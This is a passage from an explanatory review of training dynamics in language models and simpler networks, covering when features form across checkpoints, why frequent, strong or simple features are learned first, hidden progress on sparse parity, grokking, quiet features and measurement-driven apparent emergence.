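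Ablation experiments connected these features to the model's behaviour. For three kinds of task, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer, then removed the top contributors or kept only those. The tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, continuing a repeated sequence, and identifying the recipient when one of two named people gives something away, such as completing "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". Removing a few dozen of the 98,304 features disrupted performance on each task. Keeping only a few dozen restored it for the first two but not for the third, which probably requires more features working together.

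The experiments also showed features replacing one another. In a sentence that begins "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to ignore "desk" and match the verb to "teachers". Features that detect plural nouns appeared first, and features that detect the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. The feature with the most influence on the verb changed several times during training. The model's accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

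### Grammar, and the date at which it becomes visible

*Crosscoding Through Time* follows subject–verb agreement in more detail, with a measure of when each feature matters. For a sentence with one correct and one incorrect verb, the starting point is the difference

m = ln p(wrong verb) − ln p(correct verb)

which is negative when the model prefers the correct verb. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when the researchers set the feature to zero, so a positive effect means that the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect divides the size of this effect at one checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints:

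relative effect at checkpoint c = |IE_c| / ( |IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3| )

Some features of Pythia-1B have these values:

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

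The ending "-ans" is a crude clue that a noun is plural, and the model relied on it less as it came to use broader detectors. The measure shows when a feature's influence was concentrated but not how large it was, since effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 give the same values as effects of 1, 2 and 1. To avoid trivial features, the researchers considered only those with the largest effects. They estimated the effects from gradients rather than by removing each feature in turn, and labelled the features by hand, which is partly subjective.

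Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, at 128 million tokens (roughly step 64) to above 90% at 4 billion (roughly step 2,000). The model therefore acquired the ability within the first 1.4% of training. It seems to have learned agreement with irregular plurals such as "women" by about 1 billion tokens, before it could handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb.

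After 4 billion tokens, accuracy was stable, but the features continued to change. Many of the features with the largest effects mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered at only one of those points. In OLMo-1B, an open model trained on 3 trillion tokens, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activations kept changing until the end of training. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, accuracy levelled off at about 55 billion tokens. By 341 billion, the features that mattered most for agreement overlapped much more between languages, especially languages written in Latin script. The model had started with separate detectors for some languages and later used shared ones, with little visible effect on its accuracy.

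Accuracy can also give too late a date for the beginning of an ability. A model's last layer produces a list of activations h, and a matrix called the readout turns it into a score for every token. The score for a token is h · w, where w is that token's row in the matrix. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from what the model represents, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. A test of the model's answers can't separate them.

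He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the activations and the readout separately by combining one checkpoint's activations with another's readout. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B scored "is" higher than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When they passed the same activations through the readout from the end of training, "are" scored higher. Linear classifiers could also tell from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's answers reflected it. The readout reorganised mainly between steps 512 and 1,600. In small models trained from scratch, speeding up only the readout's learning closed the gap between activations and answers sooner and had little effect on the final loss.

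That window falls inside the period in which Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy rose from chance to 90%. Part of the rise may therefore come from the model learning to express a distinction it already represented. The relative indirect effect has the same limitation, because it depends on the probabilities of the two verbs, which the readout helps determine.

### Features that drift and features that split

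The direction of a feature can change while its meaning stays the same. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a method called SAE-Track, which trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint and then starts each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one. Activations change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each new autoencoder needs less than a twentieth of the usual training, and a feature usually keeps the same position in the dictionary from one checkpoint to the next.

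In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens such as "century" were present from the start. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, developed later out of what had looked like noise. To measure how well formed a feature was, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most at the end of training. They then compared the model's activations for those tokens at each earlier checkpoint:

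progress = average similarity within the group − average similarity among random tokens

This was usually high from the start for single-token features. For concepts, it started low, rose and levelled off, and the rise was usually smooth.

Progress looks smooth partly because Xu and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the step number, where a steady rise from step 1,000 to step 10,000 takes up a large part of the graph. On a linear scale, the same rise would occupy 6% of the run and look like a jump. Averaging over 25 examples can also hide abrupt changes in individual examples.

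Most features' directions changed a lot from what they were early in training, and many kept changing after the features' meanings had settled. The directions stabilized only late in training. A direction found in the finished model may therefore fail to detect the same feature at an earlier checkpoint.

Crosscoders have a separate decoder for each checkpoint, so they can follow a feature whose direction changes during training, but they sometimes split one feature into several. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all responded to long passages with repeated text. Each appeared suddenly, lasted for one continuous stretch of training and then vanished, and no two were active at the same time. A search for similar directions found three in a dictionary of 6,144 features and eight in a dictionary of 98,304, though after step 2,000 almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint.

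Ge and colleagues regard this splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. Where it happens, a single ability that formed by step 2,000 and was then gradually refined would look like a series of separate features that each appeared suddenly, most of them late in training. The features in the example contribute to copying, so splitting could also make induction features seem to emerge later than they do.

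### Subjects and more demanding tasks

Features for academic subjects seem to come later than those for grammar. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, ran 26,074 exam questions through 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and counted how many subject-related features were active. Fewer than 3% were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, rose by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and exceeded 99% at the end. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

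In a comparison of finished models of ten sizes, fewer than 5% of the features were active in models below 200 million parameters. The share jumped to about 95% between 160 million and 410 million parameters, which would mean that most of these features emerge late as model size increases, as well as late in training.

These figures probably date the features too late. Sawmya and colleagues trained their dictionary only on the finished 12-billion-parameter model and applied it unchanged to the earlier checkpoints. If directions drift as much as SAE-Track suggests, the dictionary would miss knowledge that an earlier checkpoint stored in a different direction. Drift could also explain the temporary fall of 32 points, which would otherwise mean that the model lost a third of its subject features and then recovered them. For the smaller models, the researchers rotated the activations to match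 those of the largest model as closely as possible, and a poor match would look the same as missing knowledge.

The labels are also imprecise. A language model described each feature, and the researchers assigned features to subjects by the similarity of the descriptions. The three features closest to "history" had the labels "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". Their late appearance is weak evidence about when the model learned historical facts.

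Tests of behaviour avoid these problems and cover more kinds of model. Liu and colleagues tested 91 simple tasks on models of up to 13 billion parameters, including the more recent OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. Researchers mostly cannot run such tests on much larger models. Xu and colleagues surveyed the available checkpoints and found none from the middle of training for the popular open families Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

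In Liu and colleagues' tests, language models first learned copying and simple questions about which person a word refers to. They then learned to change text to capitals or lower case, then to form plurals and other word forms, and then to translate and do other tasks that need knowledge. They learned multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning last. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks ranged from 0.64, for Pythia-410M and the largest OLMo-2, to 0.93.

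This order mostly covers a later period than the studies of Pythia's first few thousand steps. Liu and colleagues sampled roughly one checkpoint per 20 billion tokens, which in Pythia is one every 10,000 steps. By the first of these, a Pythia model has already learned word pairs, induction and basic agreement, so the tests can't show which it learned first. Copying may also have come first partly because of the test format. Each prompt contained worked examples, so a model had to be able to pick up a pattern from earlier text before it could pass any of the other tasks.

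## Why some features are learned before others

Language models learn word frequencies before grammar, and basic grammar before most academic subjects. Early and late features differ in several ways at once, so the order alone doesn't show which differences cause it. The frequency of "the", for example, is useful everywhere, is simple to store and doesn't depend on anything else the model has learned. Researchers separate these possible causes by studying networks simple enough to solve with a formula, or by inventing tasks in which they can change one property of a skill at a time.

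### Signal strength

The standard case where training can be solved mathematically is a linear network with two layers. It multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ and then by a second, W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could produce the same outputs, but the two-layer network learns them differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the whole course of its training.

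*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the example of a network that has to list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, splits the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns, or modes. One mode separates animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another trees from flowers. Each mode has a strength s, which is larger when the mode accounts for more of the data. The animal–plant mode is stronger than the bird–fish mode because it helps describe all four items rather than two.

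If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start small, the modes hardly interfere with one another. Each then reduces to two numbers: a, the weight from the mode's input pattern into the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to its output pattern. The network has learned the mode when the product ab equals s. Gradient descent on the squared error ½(s − ab)² gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

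where τ is larger for a smaller learning rate. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The solution, starting from a small value u₀, is an S-curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

At first u is tiny and grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. The growth slows as u approaches s. The mode reaches half its final strength at

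t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

For a very small start this is roughly (τ/2s) ln(1/u₀), so modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 take times in the ratio 1:2:4. The exact times are slightly closer together because s also appears inside the logarithm. With u₀ = 10⁻⁶ and τ = 1, they are:

| Strength of mode | Two layers: time to half strength | Two layers: time from 10% to 90% | One layer: time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
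| 4 | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 2.20 | 0.69 |

When the mode of strength 4 reaches half its final value, the mode of strength 2 has reached only 0.1% of its own. The network therefore learns in stages, with long plateaus between fairly quick changes.

A one-layer network has a single weight w for each mode, which follows τ dw/dt = s − w, where s is the mode's strength. If w starts at zero, then w = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). The weight for a stronger mode has further to go but grows proportionally faster, so all the weights reach half their final values at the same time.

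The difference comes from multiplying the layers. In the two-layer network, the slope for a contains the factor b. If s is 1 and both weights are 0.001, the slope for a is only about 0.001, compared with 1 in the one-layer network, even though the two-layer network has learned almost nothing. As b grows, a grows faster, which makes b grow faster too. *Position* calls this the dynamical feedback principle. Compounding turns a modest difference in growth rates into a large difference in size. By the time one mode has grown a millionfold, a mode growing at half the rate has grown only a thousandfold.

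Smaller initial weights delay the learning of a feature without lengthening the transition. The rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes (τ/2s) ln 81 whatever the starting value u₀, but the delay before this rise increases with ln(1/u₀). Large initial weights shorten the delay and make the stages overlap.

The 2018 study extended the example to items related by a branching family tree. In such data, broad distinctions have larger strengths than fine ones, so a two-layer network learns them first. This order can cause temporary mistakes. When the network has learned that a salmon is an animal but hasn't yet separated fish from birds, it increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, and this prediction weakens once it learns to separate the two. Saxe and colleagues point out that children also generally learn broad categories before narrow ones, and sometimes hold false beliefs that they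 can't have learned from experience.

### Beyond linear networks

Real networks also apply a curved function to the activations between layers. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues trained a network that used the S-shaped function tanh on 32 items from an artificial family tree. Its modes developed much as the formula predicted, though the researchers expected the agreement to depend on the problem.

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, explain why the result extends further. A hidden unit in a simple network outputs v · φ(ux), where u and v are weights and φ is a smooth curve through zero. Close to zero, φ is nearly a straight line, so the output is roughly proportional to v · u · x. This is again a product of two weights. The same reasoning covers any layer made of interchangeable units, including the channels of an image network, attention heads and the "experts" of a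 mixture-of-experts model. Near the small weights at the start of training, the layer's output is approximately

f(x) ≈ f₀ + Σ wᵢᵀ A(x) wᵢ

where f₀ is the output when all weights are zero, wᵢ lists the weights of unit i, and the matrix A(x) depends only on the architecture and the input. When the features don't interact, a feature with growth rate r appears at about (1/r) ln(1/ε), where ε is the scale of the initial weights. This is the law for the linear network again, and adding up many such S-curves can give a power law.

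In experiments with initial weights of scale 0.01, the approximation followed the original networks almost exactly. This was true even with Adam, which most developers of language models use but the theory doesn't cover. At a scale of 0.2, the approximation visibly departed from the networks. The target in these experiments was itself a quadratic form, which favours the approximation.

The result is incomplete for language models. Normalisation layers, which they use throughout, need extra treatment, and some plateaus in the experiments remain unexplained. When all the weights of an attention head start small, the approximation describes only a head that averages over every position equally, because the query and key weights, which determine which positions the head attends to, appear only in smaller fourth-order terms. An induction head has to attend to one particular position, so the simple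 formula can't predict when one forms.

### Frequency

Training averages the slopes over all the examples in a batch, so a feature that matters in 1% of examples gets a training signal from only 1% of them. In the two-layer model of *Position*, a feature's growth rate is proportional to its frequency. Suppose a property is +1 or −1 in a share p of the examples and zero in the rest, and the correct output contains S times that property. The network then learns the property along an S-curve with growth rate 2Sp, so halving the frequency doubles the time needed to learn it.

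Frequency also matters in a one-layer network, where the share of a feature's effect learned by time t is 1 − e^(−pt), with p the feature's frequency. Common features finish sooner, but rare ones start improving immediately. Unequal frequencies are therefore enough to produce an order, and multiplying layers together separates the learning into stages.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* tests how frequency affects learning order, using 64 artificial tasks that are equally difficult but differ in frequency. The network generally learned the more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

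How much later a network learns rare skills depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into weight changes. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two independent tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn. They then compared optimisers in a simplified model of two skills. With plain gradient descent, the time to learn the rare skill grew in proportion to 1/p. With sign descent, a special case of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount in a direction set by the sign of its slope, the rare skill never took much more than twice as long as the common one. Adam's usual settings gave results in between.

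Suppose the common skill gives a weight a slope of 1.0 and the rare skill gives it −0.1. The total is 0.9, so sign descent moves the weight to suit the common skill. Once the network learns that skill, the common skill's slope falls to zero and the total becomes −0.1. Sign descent then moves the weight in full-sized steps to suit the rare skill. Plain gradient descent would take steps a ninth as large as those at the start.

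The researchers call this the Domino effect: one skill begins to improve rapidly just as another finishes. They describe it as competition for a limited resource, in which each skill receives a share of every update:

share of skill i = pᵢuᵢ / (Σ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

Here uᵢ is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, and N₀ represents effort lost to noise. If two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and N₀ = 0, the rare skill gets 10% of each update at first. By the time the network has learned 99% of the common skill, it has learned 40% of the rare one, and the rare skill's share of each update has risen to 87%.

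If every skill is far more frequent than the next and nothing is lost to noise, this simplifies to the Domino model. The network learns one skill at a time, most frequent first, and each takes the same time t₀. For four skills, each 100 times rarer than the one before, the finishing times are in the ratio 1:2:3:4. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the ratio would be 1 : 100 : 10,000 : 1,000,000. This difference in spacing also changes the scaling exponent that a theory of many skills predicts. In simulations with smaller differences in frequency, the learning of different skills overlapped and the curves were smoother.

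Another experiment supports the idea of competition. Networks were trained to square two numbers, one of which was zero 99% of the time. Ordinary networks learned to square the common number first and the rare one later. Networks with a separate part for each number did not learn them in that sequence.

### Simplicity

Networks also tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. When a network learns a wavy curve, it usually fits the broad shape before the fine ripples. Researchers call this spectral bias because fine ripples have a high frequency, meaning many waves per unit of length.

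Signal strength can produce this bias. Ziyin and colleagues built a network whose target was a sum of waves, in which wave k had k cycles and a height proportional to 1/k^β. They also scaled down the network's response to wave k by 1/k^θ. The formula then predicts that wave k appears at a time proportional to k^(θ+β). With both exponents equal to 1, the wave with ten cycles takes about 100 times as long to appear as the wave with one. The researchers chose these exponents, so the example demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't establish that real data have the same structure.

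Liu and colleagues give language models' progression from single-word frequencies to longer and longer sequences as an example of simplicity bias. But we would expect much the same progression if models simply learned more frequent patterns first. A pair of tokens can't occur more often than either of its tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the same text provides far fewer examples of each pair, on average, than of each token.

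Liu and colleagues add that researchers often leave "simple" underspecified, and that definitions made for mathematical functions can't measure the complexity of a task such as translation. The complexity ratings that Ge and colleagues collected explained little of the variation in when features formed. Simplicity needs a definition that doesn't reduce to strength or frequency if it is to count as a separate cause. One candidate is the difficulty of finding a solution.

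### Difficulty of search

Sparse parity is a task designed to be hard to learn through small improvements. Each input is a string of n random bits, such as 0110100. The answer depends only on the bits at a hidden set of k positions. It is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The training data includes the inputs and answers but not the hidden positions.

Finding only some of the hidden positions doesn't improve a network's accuracy on this task. If the hidden positions are 2, 5, 6 and 9, a network that has found only 2, 5 and 6 still can't do better than chance, because bit 9 is equally likely to leave the answer unchanged or reverse it. No single bit correlates with the answer, and neither does any combination that leaves out a hidden position.

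With n = 64 bits and k = 4 hidden positions, there are 635,376 possible sets of positions. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 30 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the problem as statistically easy but computationally hard. It finds that many kinds of network learn the problem abruptly, after a number of steps that grows roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. Its analysis attributes this to gradient descent slowly amplifying the correct solution without visibly changing loss or accuracy, rather than finding it by chance. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) studies scaling with a version that has many parity tasks of unequal frequency.

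A feature can therefore be useful in every example and still come late. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* puts frequency and difficulty into one approximate formula:

time to learn a skill ∝ κ / p

Here p is the share of examples that need the skill, and κ is the skill's difficulty given what the network has already learned. This difficulty is the distance the weights have to move, divided by how strongly the gradients on the relevant examples push them in the right direction. Early in training on a parity task, that push is extremely weak.

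Suppose the learning time for a parity of k bits were exactly proportional to n^k, with n = 64. A four-bit parity would then take 64², or 4,096, times as long to learn as a two-bit parity if both were equally common. If every example required the four-bit parity and only one in 100 required the two-bit parity, the network would still take about 41 times as long to learn the four-bit parity.

### Dependence on other skills

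The difficulty of a skill also changes as the network learns other things. A network has to fit a steep and unusual curve to compute x⁸ directly, but one that can already square a number only needs to repeat that operation three times in a row.

*Physics of Skill Learning* isolates this effect in an experiment with a small network. The network received 32 bits and had to compute three parities equally often: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and all four bits together. It began to learn the four-bit parity just as it reached perfect accuracy on both pairs. The Domino effect could explain this timing even if the four-bit task didn't depend on the pairs, since a harder task has smaller slopes at the start and may get its share of the updates only after the easier tasks are learned. To check, the researchers replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated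 to the pairs. The network learned this parity much later, so it must have made some use of the pairs when learning the original four-bit task.

A network can learn a rare skill before a frequent one if the frequent skill depends on the rare one. In a simulation with three skills, the most frequent skill depended on the second most frequent, which depended on the rarest. The network learned the rarest skill first and the most frequent last.

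Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a case in which a network learned a task with the preliminary skills and failed without them. Their inputs had 64 random bits plus four control bits that indicated which task to solve. Each of the four simple tasks was to compute the parity of a separate set of four bits. The composite task was to compute the parity of all 16 of those bits, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64.

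When 40 networks with two hidden layers were trained on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite task, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it, although they saw up to five times as many examples of it. After learning the simple tasks, a network can solve the composite one by taking the parity of four numbers it already computes, instead of searching for the 16 relevant bits.

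Deeper networks did better, as this explanation suggests. With one hidden layer, only 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they learned more slowly. But networks with one hidden layer still did better than those trained on the composite task alone, so reusing an early layer's results in a later layer can't fully explain the benefit. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that narrow training works in many real domains. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to be trained on a broad collection of text.

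A network may learn a skill before the simpler skills it could be built from. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* describes pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task combines the answer to its "parent" with a new parity. The network learned the parents first when child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as parent tasks, but it learned most of the children first when they were five times as frequent, apparently by solving them directly. Direct solutions could also explain why Liu and colleagues found 22 composite tasks that language models learned before at least one of the component tasks.

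The same study includes a modest test of the κ/p formula outside parity tasks. A three-layer transformer learned to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346, from 300 examples. Among the components the researchers recovered from its checkpoints, later ones tended to be less frequent and to have a lower ratio of frequency to estimated difficulty. The researchers estimated difficulty crudely, from how many groups of weights changed together, and have not tested the formula on natural language.

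### Whether important features come first

In *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, Nam (2024) describes training in which networks learn the more important features in sequence. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) conclude from image recognition experiments that "the most important features emerge first". They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and split the trained network's activations into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one pass through the training images, while some with little variance settled only in the last passes. They found no such order among individual neurons.

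This result fits the theory of signal strength, but importance here means variance, and a direction with little variance can still distinguish two similar breeds of dog. The same slight drift in the activations also changes a small component by a larger fraction of its size, which could make it seem to settle later.

In the linear model, the features that reduce the loss most are learned first if features are independent, equally frequent and equally hard to find. A mode of strength s then lowers the squared error by s²/2 and takes time roughly proportional to 1/s to learn, so stronger modes reduce the loss more and are learned sooner. If features differ only in frequency, the more frequent ones reduce the loss more and are learned first.

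When strength and frequency both vary, the order can already go wrong. Take two features in the two-layer model from *Position*, each starting at 10⁻⁶:

| | Share of examples (p) | Size of effect (S) | Reduction in loss (½pS²) | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, large effect | 0.01 | 10 | 0.5 | 81 |
| Common, small effect | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1 | 35 |

The rare feature reduces the loss five times as much but takes more than twice as long to learn. The growth rate depends on S, while the reduction in loss depends on S², so gradient descent learns features with large effects on rare examples more slowly than the reduction in loss would suggest. Even when features are independent and equally difficult, a network may not learn them in order of their effect on average loss.

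If importance means how many other features depend on a feature, then important features are learned first only in a limited sense. A strict prerequisite must be learned before its dependents, but it can still be learned after many unrelated features. If it is rare or hard to find, the features that depend on it are delayed too. How much a feature matters to people has no direct effect on the order, because the gradients depend only on prediction error. A warning about a dangerous combination of medicines receives as much training signal as any other fact of the same frequency, strength and difficulty.

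The clearest exceptions to the tendency for common features to be learned first are mechanisms that are common but difficult to learn. Induction heads are a plausible example in language models. Repeated names and phrases are common in ordinary text, but copying them requires two attention heads working together. Models learn to do this after they learn word pairs, though still very early in a full training run. They learn multi-step arithmetic much later, but compared with copying, it is probably rarer in the training text, harder for training to find, and more dependent on other skills. Its late arrival therefore can't show which of these causes matters most.

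## Learning that the loss does not show

A network can do a task only once it has learned and connected every part of the mechanism it needs, so a capability can appear long after the network has learned most of the parts. Tests can also make a gradual improvement look sudden.

### Steady progress during a plateau

Networks usually stay at chance on sparse parity for a long time and then solve it quickly. If they found the hidden positions by random search, some lucky runs would finish almost immediately. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none did. How long a run took also depended heavily on its initial weights and much less on which examples it saw.

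The slopes at the start of training explain this. Suppose each bit is +1 or −1, so the answer is the product of the hidden bits. Take a single unit that adds up all the bits and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With 65 bits and four hidden positions, the average slope is about 0.0008 in size for weights at the hidden positions and 0.00004 for the rest. But on any one example the slope is 0, 1 or −1, so a batch needs roughly 800,000 examples before the noise in its average falls to 0.0008. With smaller batches, no single step reveals the hidden positions, but over many steps the noise tends to cancel and the difference adds up.

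To follow this process, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

ρ(t) = max |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

This quantity rose steadily while the loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it followed a different course when the network trained on noise. Researchers use the term "progress measure" for a quantity that changes gradually before the visible improvement and helps to predict it.

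The researchers could work out the whole course of training for a simplified network that multiplies *k* sums together. The slope for each relevant weight is the product of the other *k* − 1 relevant weights, so the weights grow faster as they get larger, as they do in a two-layer linear network. With three or more hidden positions, the share of training time the network spends at an error of 49% or worse approaches 100% as the number of bits grows.

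### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported a different kind of delay, which they called grokking. Small transformers reached perfect accuracy on their training examples, but often improved on unseen examples only much later, and then sharply. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network was doing during this delay.

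The network learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 30 gives 17 because 130 is 17 more than 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and soon memorised this training set, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the set.

The finished network adds numbers by adding angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For each possible answer *c* to *a* + *b*, it computes

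cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and combines the results. Each cosine is 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise. If the five count equally, the correct answer to 100 + 30 scores 5. The answer 18 scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

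Knowing the mechanism allowed Nanda and colleagues to define two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it shows how well the new circuit would do by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples without those frequencies, so it shows how well the network would do from memory. The two measures divide training into three stages:

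| Passes through the training set | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle stage, the network gradually came to rely on the circuit even for pairs it had memorised. Its performance on unseen pairs improved suddenly afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and without it or some similar pressure, these networks did not grok. Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the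 Inside* (2026), their account correctly predicted further effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

Grokking is a poor model of language-model pretraining in that it depends on many passes through a small training set. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared. Their more general result is that a circuit can form over thousands of steps without changing the loss. However, both of their measures require knowing the finished mechanism, so they could determine when it formed only afterward, and they could not predict when the test loss would improve.

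### Quiet features

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress in networks trained without repeating any example. They trained 18,544 models on ten tasks with well-known solutions, including binary addition and multiplication, searching a graph, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Training budgets ranged from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (10¹⁶ for multiplication), and at each budget they tried many model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates. On six tasks, the best loss at each budget barely improved over a wide range of budgets and then fell rapidly. Single training runs showed similar plateaus and drops.

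Standard solutions to these tasks produce known intermediate results, such as the carries in an addition. To find out when a model represented these results, the researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, on its activations at every layer and token position. They trained each probe on 10,000 examples that were not in the model's training data. As a baseline, they used probes on networks with random weights, because even random activations contain some information about the input.

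The probes detected several intermediate results before the loss on the task began to fall. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features" and those that appear during or after the fall "loud features". Binary addition shows why a feature can be quiet. Each digit of the answer depends on three bits, the two input bits in that column and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A model that represents the carry but can't yet combine it with both input bits still does no better than chance on that digit. As in sparse parity, the partial result is useful only once the model can do the rest of the calculation.

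A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers also removed quiet features from trained models. They shifted the activations *x* by the smallest amount that left the probe undecided,

x* = x − (w · x + b) w / |w|²

where *w* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant. They then compared the accuracy with that after removing a random direction:

| Task | Quiet feature removed | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
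|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
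| Graph search, 11 points | Points waiting to be visited | −43.6 |

The carry matters in every case, but the results for the next bit are erratic, and removing the same feature in multiplication had almost no effect. The experiment also tests models that could already do the task, at least most of the time, so it can't show that they used the representation that had formed during the plateau. Many quiet features became harder to detect in models trained with larger budgets, which may mean that those models had replaced them.

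Evidence of this kind is scarcer for natural language. Pythia-1B's activations distinguished singular from plural subjects before its answers did, but the delay came from the readout rather than from missing parts of a calculation.

### Jumps that come from the measure

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For many of these abilities, performance stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring method usually causes this pattern.

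Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. An exact-match test counts only answers with no mistakes, so the expected score is *p*¹⁰:

| Probability per token (*p*) | Loss per token (−ln *p*) | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
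| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a percentage point to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 points. A small test exaggerates the contrast. With 100 questions and *p* = 0.6, the model has a 55% chance of getting none right, so it would often seem to lack the ability.

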